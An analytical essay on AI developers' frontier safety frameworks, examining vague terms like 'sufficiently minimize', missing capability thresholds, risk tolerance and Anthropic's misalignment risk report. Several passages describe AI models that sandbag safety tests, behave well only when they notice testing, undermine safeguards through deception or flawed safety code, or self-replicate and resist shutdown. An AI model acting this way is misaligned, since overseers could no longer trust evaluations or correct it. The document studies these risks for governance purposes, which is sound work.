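# What AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks leave undecided: definitions, capability thresholds and rules for conflicts with commercial goals

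## What is a frontier safety framework, and what can it leave open?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Most often these are helping someone make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The developer may respond with safeguards, such as restricting who uses a model, monitoring what they do with it, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) against theft. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer is supposed to stop. Developers adopt these frameworks voluntarily, although California law now requires large developers to publish a similar document.

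A framework's wording determines how much a developer is obliged to do, and developers have left some of the wording that would settle hard cases vague or missing. Such cases now arise in practice. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before.

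### Who publishes them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models. By December 2025, twelve developers had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The count depends a little on what qualifies. In the survey's March edition, METR noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents but did not include them.

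The twelve frameworks differ in what they include. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three, and Cohere had none of them. All twelve frameworks had a provision for updating the policy.

| Developer | Framework | Latest known version | Entry holds as of |
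|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | – | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | – | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | – | December 2025 |
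| xAI | Risk Management Framework | – | December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | – | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | – | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | – | December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | – | December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | – | December 2025 |

A dash means that METR's list has no version number. The entries dated December 2025 come from that list, and any of those developers may have issued a newer text during 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but two weeks later OpenAI was still applying it to Astra and linking to the April 2025 update. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is a companion document that explains how the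 company's practices correspond to new legal requirements, and it does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

METR's first survey of these policies, in August 2024, covered three. By the following March the number had risen to twelve, in large part because of a deadline for companies to publish them. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published by the UK government, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Four more companies joined later. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

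In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to give examples. They also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

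The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds later. The companies could also change their approaches over time, provided that they published their reasons.

Developers were also free to choose what to measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the main options. A compute threshold counts the computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. A risk threshold caps the estimated likelihood and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct measure, but AI developers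 have no comparable accident record from which to estimate it. An outcome-based threshold depends on whether the model could uniquely enable a route to a specified intolerable event. Most developers chose a capability threshold, which describes something the model can do, as a workable compromise.

Under the Seoul text, companies compare the risk that remains after safeguards with the threshold. A capability threshold cannot be used for this comparison, because restricting access to a model or guarding its weights does not make the model less capable. A developer that uses capability thresholds therefore needs a further standard for how much residual risk it will accept.

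### The common form

With both standards in view, the core of most frameworks fits into one sentence with five slots:

> If a model reaches capability T, apply safeguards S until residual risk is below R, as judged by D, unless exception X applies.

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, fills every slot. If a model can break into six of ten test networks without human help (T), Larkfield will sell access only to vetted customers and monitor every session (S). These restrictions stay in place until fewer than one in a thousand attempts by hired testers, given 200 hours, produces a working attack (R). A committee of three, none from sales, decides whether the testers' results meet that standard (D). The one exception is a written request from the national cyber agency for access to defend its own networks (X).

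The numbers are arbitrary, and a success rate in tests is only a stand-in for real risk. But anyone with the results could tell whether Larkfield had kept its rule. Leaving any one slot open would prevent that check, for reasons that depend on the slot.

If T is "a model has dangerous cyber capabilities", Larkfield still has to act once it concludes that a model is dangerous, but it controls when it reaches that conclusion. It could argue that a model that breaks into nine of the ten networks doesn't count because real networks have people defending them.

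Leaving S open does less harm if R is fixed, because Larkfield can choose its methods but still has to reach the figure. Anthropic has deliberately moved in this direction. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that a fixed list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it would rather describe the argument a developer should be able to make. Fixing S and leaving R open is worse, because Larkfield can then vet its customers, monitor their sessions and consider its commitment met, even if the testers repeatedly extract a working attack. If both are open, Larkfield only has to take some measure, whatever the result.

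Developers fill R with an adjective more often than any other slot. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version before this year's rewrite, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI's framework, in a passage METR reproduces, says the company will not deploy models at its High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. METR noted in a March 2025 footnote that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level. Critics see this as the main weakness. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of version 2, judged it better structured than its predecessor but complained that the passages on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness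 Framework* (2025) had presented the same version as bringing stronger requirements for what sufficient minimization means in practice. Both can be right, because a developer can add to the list of things it will check without stating how sure it has to be that its safeguards are sufficient.

If D is open, the person who most wants to release the model can also be the one who clears it. This matters more when T and R are adjectives rather than numbers, because the judge then in effect writes the rule each time instead of reading off a result. Anthropic gives the final determination to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, is less specific. It describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's life and adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with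 an internal Safety Advisory Group, but it does not specify which ones.

If a voluntary policy leaves X, the exception, blank, the developer may simply not have said yet what it will do when a safeguard would make it lose a large contract or its lead over a rival. The blank looks like the strictest possible rule, but the developer can amend the policy at any time and add an exception when it wants one. A written exception, however generous, at least lets outsiders see in advance where the obligation ends.

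### Four kinds of deferral

Deferral here means leaving a slot open, either to a later version or to case-by-case judgment. The four kinds of deferral differ in how much they give an outsider to check.

One kind of gap is a definition that the developer promises to supply later. Anthropic's policy graded safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels, and until March 2025 it committed the company to defining the evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. Magic, a company building coding models, similarly committed to working out detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed a frontier coding model. This kind of gap has a deadline, and outsiders can notice when it passes.

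Frameworks leave some terms, such as "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "strong argument", to judgment, and developers have no deadline for defining them. Anthropic's current policy calls for developers to make strong arguments that their systems are safe, but Anthropic acknowledges there that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. That is a fair reason not to invent a number, but it gives outsiders no way to show that Microsoft has judged wrongly.

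A threshold can also be clearly defined but have no specified test. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define much of this: the team might have millions of dollars, the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But in the same document, Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also lists how to tell when a threshold has been crossed among its open questions. Outsiders know what a test would need to measure and could in principle build one, but the developer has not agreed to accept the result.

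The last kind of gap is a missing conflict rule, where the developer has not decided in advance what takes priority when safety conflicts with commercial or competitive goals. A framework can have rules for some conflicts and still leave others open. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. The policy makes no such commitment if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards. For situations outside its listed scenarios, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing". This expresses an inclination, so outsiders won't know what the company will do until such a situation arises.

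### Deferral and revision

Developers also revise what they had already decided. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, with a public log of the changes. In May 2025, for instance, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Readers can compare the two wordings and judge for themselves whether the change was sensible.

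A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an outsider with the facts could have said, the day before the change, that the developer was in breach. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished its most recent round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial, but outsiders could hold Anthropic to account for it only because the policy gave a specific interval. A commitment to minimize a risk "sufficiently" would not give them a comparable way to identify a breach.

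Sometimes a single change both revises a commitment and removes the deadline for a deferred decision. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, saying that capability thresholds do not come naturally in discrete levels. It committed instead to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

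## Which words that decide the outcome have no definition?

A developer applying its framework to a new model has to decide whether a potential harm is severe enough for the policy to cover, and whether the chance of that harm, with safeguards in place, is small enough to go ahead. OpenAI uses figures to define how severe the harm must be, but both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on adjectives to describe how small the chance must be.

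### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm, in a footnote, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. "Thousands" could begin at two thousand or at five, but most imaginable events fall clearly on one side of the line. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would count, and one that cost $5 billion and hurt nobody would not. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

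OpenAI's definition of severe harm affects what it tests for. The company tracks a capability closely only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, saying that such risks did not meet these criteria, and left political manipulation to its usage rules. A critic who thinks a manipulated election is a severe harm at least has a stated definition to argue against.

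Anthropic's equivalent term is "catastrophic risk". In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic applies it to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI and gives two examples, existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term "in its plain meaning" and leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate compliance documents. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does have a benchmark, since it concerns weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. For known weapons, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

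Suppose that terrorists used a known nerve agent to kill 5,000 people. That would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it is hard to tell whether it would meet Anthropic's. The attack would not threaten humanity's existence and would kill far fewer people than COVID-19, which killed millions, yet most people would call 5,000 deaths a catastrophe in the plain meaning of the word. If Anthropic found that a model made such an attack more likely but not a pandemic, its wording would support either decision. An advantage of using a plain meaning is that a developer cannot dismiss a harm for falling slightly short of a figure.

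Neither definition includes a probability. OpenAI's figures would let anyone classify a disaster afterwards, but the company has to decide beforehand, when it can only estimate what might happen. The figures help it choose which risks to study, but they don't set how much of such a risk it will accept.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model before deploying it, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then considers the report together with the model's capabilities and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the group is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, it recommends deployment.

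According to an appendix, a team could establish sufficiency by showing that every plausible known route to severe harm is "sufficiently addressed" by at least one of three claims: that malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. This is circular, because it uses "sufficiently" to explain sufficiency. The monitoring claim also depends on what counts as acceptable, since monitors have to stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame".

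OpenAI comes closer to a test than this wording suggests. The company says it will identify a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold" for the safeguard to reach. The possible measures in the appendix include the resources that hired attackers need to break a safeguard, the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), and how often testers manage to open a given number of accounts unnoticed. Each could have a numerical threshold, but OpenAI gives none and warns that the examples are not a definitive checklist for any particular launch.

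It is difficult to prove that the standard has not been met. One successful jailbreak would not prove it, because monitoring might still have caught the user. If safeguards turn out not to work as expected, OpenAI undertakes to validate that information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is sensible but doesn't amount to admitting a breach. Even a disaster would be inconclusive, since a risk reduced to one in ten thousand will occasionally come true. The clearest evidence would be procedural: a model launched without a Safeguards Report, a safeguard with no efficacy threshold, or a launch after a safeguard had missed its threshold. Outsiders would need to see the reports to find any of these, but OpenAI reserves the right to summarize or redact what it publishes.

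The April 2025 version also dropped an older method, in which OpenAI reran its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. The company calls that method flawed, with good reason, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer when an attacker rephrases it. But the old method produced a result on the same scale as the capability threshold. The new one examines each safeguard more thoroughly but ends in an overall judgment instead.

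### "Strong argument"

Anthropic asks developers whose models reach its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons to make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. For AI systems that might pursue goals of their own, it asks for a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and "substantially" more likely. Readers have to interpret how strong the argument must be, how large an increase in likelihood counts and what qualifies as a catastrophe.

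The standard is more specific in other respects. Anthropic names the attackers to consider, the routes they might take, and what the argument will probably need to include. For novel weapons, the argument will probably need to show security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. In its own plans, Anthropic also commits to keeping filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. An outsider with access to both generations of filter could check this by attacking them with the same methods and comparing the results.

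Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make these strong arguments. It expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned systems, but does not guarantee it. Since developers may judge such arguments differently, Anthropic suggests that third parties decide which are adequate.

Critics can challenge a published argument in more ways than a finding that risk is "sufficiently" low. They can show that a premise is false, that the developer missed a route to harm, or that the conclusion does not follow. The August 2026 Risk Report contains a possible example of a premise that failed in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

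From October 2024, Anthropic required any system open to the general public to pass intensive attack testing. For internal use and for "sufficiently trusted" users, it required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. It did not define "sufficiently trusted", so whether eleven months without filters broke the policy of the time may depend on how far Anthropic could trust its contractors and how closely it watched them.

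### A risk assessment in words

The same *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out Anthropic's argument about the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web, the report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It consists of eight claims, most graded by likelihood or size of risk.

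| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment is present throughout a model's behavior, and unknown | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Anthropic can mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
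| 6. Anthropic can mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Threat modeling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

The third claim depends on four others. In two of them, Anthropic judges unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", basing one on experience with its earlier models and the other on tests of these models' behavior. In the other two, it judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", basing one on experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behavior and the other on an examination of how it trained these models. Anthropic concludes from the four claims that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

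Whether that step is sound depends on how far the four pieces of evidence are independent, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let "unlikely" mean a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" 35%. These values are invented for illustration. Suppose also that the chance was even before anyone looked at the evidence. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and about 0.54. If the four pieces of evidence are fully independent, their odds multiply:

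> 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of just under 2%, which can fairly be called "very unlikely". But if the four pieces of evidence overlap completely, for instance because earlier models seemed safe only because of the same tests, together they are worth no more than the best one, and the probability stays at 20%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. "Very unlikely" fits both cases, whereas figures would let a reader see how much independence the argument assumes.

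The difference affects the later claims too. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards work 60% of the time, the chance of having a pervasively misaligned model and no working protection against it is about 0.7% in the first case and 8% in the second. People who would accept a 0.7% risk might well reject an 8% one. Catastrophe would be less likely than either figure, because the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be capable of it.

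"Expected harm" usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count as a large expected harm. Calling expected harm low therefore requires some idea of how large the disaster would be, but Anthropic's plain meaning of "catastrophic" covers a very wide range of sizes.

Anthropic lists reasons why it might be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Models might also notice that they are being tested more often than it thinks. This would especially weaken the argument, because part of the third claim depends on behavioral tests, and a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would pass them. Evidence that models often do this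 would give outsiders a concrete reason to call the argument weak. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, although its own policy warns that, for more advanced systems, AI involvement in such analysis could make the evidence suspect.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The change is informative, but Anthropic's policy attaches no fixed consequence to it and names no rating at which the company must stop. Anthropic commits to explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Under that rule, a higher risk can be acceptable if the expected benefits have also grown, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much added benefit would justify a given increase in risk.

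### What METR made of it

A developer that judges its own arguments has an obvious conflict of interest, and METR has been reviewing Anthropic's. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated AI research. The second version anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinions. Outside review can help improve an argument, at least when the developer is willing to revise it.

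The outside check of the August report's misalignment argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the reasoning was coherent, but had no separate evidence to check the facts behind it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic's policy for a full external review is less strict, and lets reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

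In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR's verdict on the Risk Report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer can think an argument is poorly constructed and still accept its conclusion for other reasons. But Anthropic's standard is a strong argument, so a correct conclusion alone does not meet it.

METR had much better access for its second review, in November, which covered the section on automated AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it doubted an important part of the basis for that rating, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning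 threshold.

Two reviewers may also agree that a risk is low when one means one in a thousand and the other means one in fifty, and neither will notice the difference unless they have agreed on a range beforehand. Reports written in words have still told readers much more than a bare probability would have. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he was at first skeptical of these periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

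### What a number would add

Aviation regulators set a numerical risk tolerance for catastrophic failures, which for large passenger aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour. The rule combines a defined event, a unit of exposure and a maximum probability, and engineers can use the known failure rates of a design's parts to work out whether it complies.

OpenAI has already defined severe harm. It could also promise, say, that no model will have more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing such a harm. To apply this rule to biological weapons, it would have to estimate how many capable groups will try to misuse the model in a year, what share of them will get past the safeguards, and what share of those will succeed because of the model's help. If it estimated that ten groups would try, 1% of them would get past the safeguards, and 1% of those would succeed, the expected number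 of disasters would be 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand. That is ten times the promised limit, so OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, treats risk tolerance as a separate indicator. It bases this indicator on the EU's code of practice, under which companies are to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, justify them, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The thresholds in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were mostly qualitative. The institute noted that OpenAI had not explained how it chose its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and it shared a more specific list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organizations.

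xAI was the exception, and its numbers show that a figure alone is not enough. In August 2025 it set a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the test results can see whether xAI has met these limits. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. At a rate of one in 20, someone who asked twenty restricted questions would have about a 64% chance of at least one answer, if the model's failures were independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute found that neither limit was connected to a specific threat or to any particular safeguard. They measure the model's behavior on a test and do not say how much risk to the public xAI is prepared to accept.

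The main objection to a true risk tolerance is that nobody can estimate the inputs well enough. If each of the three estimates in the example above could be ten times too high or too low, the answer ranges from one disaster in a million years to one every year, and a limit of one in 10,000 falls in the middle of that range. A developer that wanted to launch could choose inputs that put the risk below the limit. Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. In 2024 it removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

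This is a good argument against trusting the final figure, but a weaker one for using adjectives instead. A committee that declares a risk "low" has had to form some view of the same three quantities, and leaving them out does not make them less uncertain. If it publishes its estimates with their ranges, a biologist can object that 1% is far too low for the share of groups that would succeed. The width of the range is also useful, since a developer whose estimates run from one in a million to near certainty has little basis for calling the risk low.

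OpenAI already requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Publishing those thresholds before testing a model, and the results afterwards, would be a more modest step that avoids most of the objection. Outsiders could then check part of what OpenAI means by "sufficiently", because attack tests can measure how well safeguards work even when nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

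## Which capability thresholds are missing or have no test?

Under most frameworks, a developer applies its strongest safeguards only after it concludes that a model has reached a capability threshold. Some frameworks leave out certain dangers, or name them without setting a level at which the developer would have to act. More often, a developer describes the level in words but doesn't commit to a test that would show whether a model has reached it. Developers very rarely give both a test and a pass mark.

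Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all changed their frameworks since METR's December 2025 list. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. By July, Meta had replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The xAI row in the table below covers only the two numerical limits the company set in August 2025. A dash means there is no known example.

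| Developer | Danger not covered | Named, no threshold | Threshold, no deciding test | Test with a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Cyberattack, manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons | – | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | – |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Persuasion | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | – |
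| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | – | – | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, misalignment, automated AI research | – |
| Meta (Advanced AI Scaling Framework) | Manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons | – | Chemical and biological risks, cyberattack, loss of control | – |
| xAI (August 2025 limits) | – | – | – | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, dishonesty on the MASK test |

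An entry further to the right is not necessarily safer, because a developer can set a pass mark for a test that measures the wrong thing, and a careful developer can act on a threshold that is described only in words.

### What happened to ASL-4

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for each AI Safety Level (ASL) in advance so that it wouldn't run out of thresholds. As Anthropic later described this promise, the ASL-4 evaluations were due by the time the company had ASL-3 models. It therefore had to stay one level ahead of its models without having to foresee every future danger at once.

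Some early thresholds were provisional. Anthropic made autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, a trigger for stronger safeguards. It has since explained that it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically upgrade the safeguards.

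In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company said that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Suppose a board approves a test of 100 virology questions and sets the threshold at 60 correct answers. If most of the answers turn out to be in textbooks, a model could score 80 and still be no help to someone in a laboratory, so the result would be a false alarm. Another model might score only 40 but be very good at finding suppliers who don't check their customers, and the test would miss that risk.

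An affirmative case is stricter than a fixed test in one respect. Under a fixed test, any model that scores below the cutoff passes, whereas the new rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic. But Anthropic also judged whether its own case was good enough, so outsiders could no longer determine the result from the test scores.

The October 2024 revision also complicated the promise about ASL-4, whose deadline depended on developing ASL-3 models. Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and used it only for groups of safeguards, so an ASL-3 model could have meant either a model that required ASL-3 safeguards or one that Anthropic had decided to protect with them.

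In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to have the evaluations ready, calling it an unnecessary complexity and arguing that thresholds do not come in discrete levels. The argument has some merit. A model might automate the work of junior researchers long before it could help a state develop new weapons, and a single label such as ASL-4 would tie the two abilities together. In the same update, Anthropic did describe some capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3 safeguards. It added a threshold for substantially helping the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and it split its threshold for automated AI research in two.

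Anthropic's reason justifies dropping the levels better than it justifies dropping the deadline. Anthropic could have promised to define a test for each threshold separately, for example before any model came within a stated distance of it. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and it could keep that promise without changing anything.

The February 2026 rewrite dropped future levels, and Anthropic now uses ASL labels only for safeguards already in place. For more capable models it asks for strong arguments instead, because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. If a model can automate AI research, for instance, the argument has to cover users backed by the most powerful states and malicious insiders, including the developer's own chief executive. This requirement is demanding, and in some ways more informative than a level number.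 But it specifies what a developer must prove once a model has crossed the threshold, not how to find out whether it has, which was the subject of the old promise.

If Anthropic had defined ASL-4 safeguards, they would presumably have narrowed the gap between what it recommends to the industry and what it plans to do itself for models that reach the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that developers protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. For its own models, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and to giving policymakers recommendations on early detection. It expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons but makes no such statement for novel ones.

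### The missing threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one. Anthropic doesn't specifically explain why in its policy. It says only that it wants to keep the policy focused on the central measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns.

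Two arguments made elsewhere might explain the omission, but neither is a good reason for having no threshold. In its review of OpenAI's framework, AI Lab Watch called cyber and biological misuse relatively low-stakes so long as the developer can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. That argument applies equally to biological weapons, which Anthropic's policy covers with two thresholds. Google DeepMind recommends security only somewhat above the second of RAND's five levels for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because defenders can automate too, but it still has a cyber threshold.

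Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. Such an incident could be relevant to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems if a model went beyond what its operators intended. But a model that was expert at breaking into systems but did so only when a user asked would not reach any of Anthropic's thresholds through that skill alone. Anthropic could still assess the danger in a Risk Report, since its policy's thresholds set only the minimum that a report must cover.

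### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI is more open about its unfinished thresholds, which it lists separately. Its three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process through connected equipment without human intervention.

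Five further capabilities are research categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI lists a potential response for each.

| Research category | Potential response |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging: performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Use a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
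| Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Turn it into a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards: for example, by deception or by planting flaws in safety code | Require safeguards that hold up against this ability if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological: helping someone to create such a threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

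OpenAI puts a capability on this list if measuring it rigorously requires more research, or if it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other harms. Sandbagging is an example of the second kind. If a model hides its skill in a biology test, OpenAI might release it without the safeguards it needs.

OpenAI requires a tracked capability to be measurable, so it has no thresholds for some dangers that it understands poorly but that may still be serious. A threshold that nobody can measure would achieve little, and OpenAI sensibly promises to develop threat models and evaluations for these capabilities and to share summaries where feasible. But it gives no deadline and says only that it will review the research periodically. For autonomous replication, it may respond by starting to track the capability, but it does not specify what finding would lead it to do so. OpenAI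 might therefore write the threshold only after a model can already copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown.

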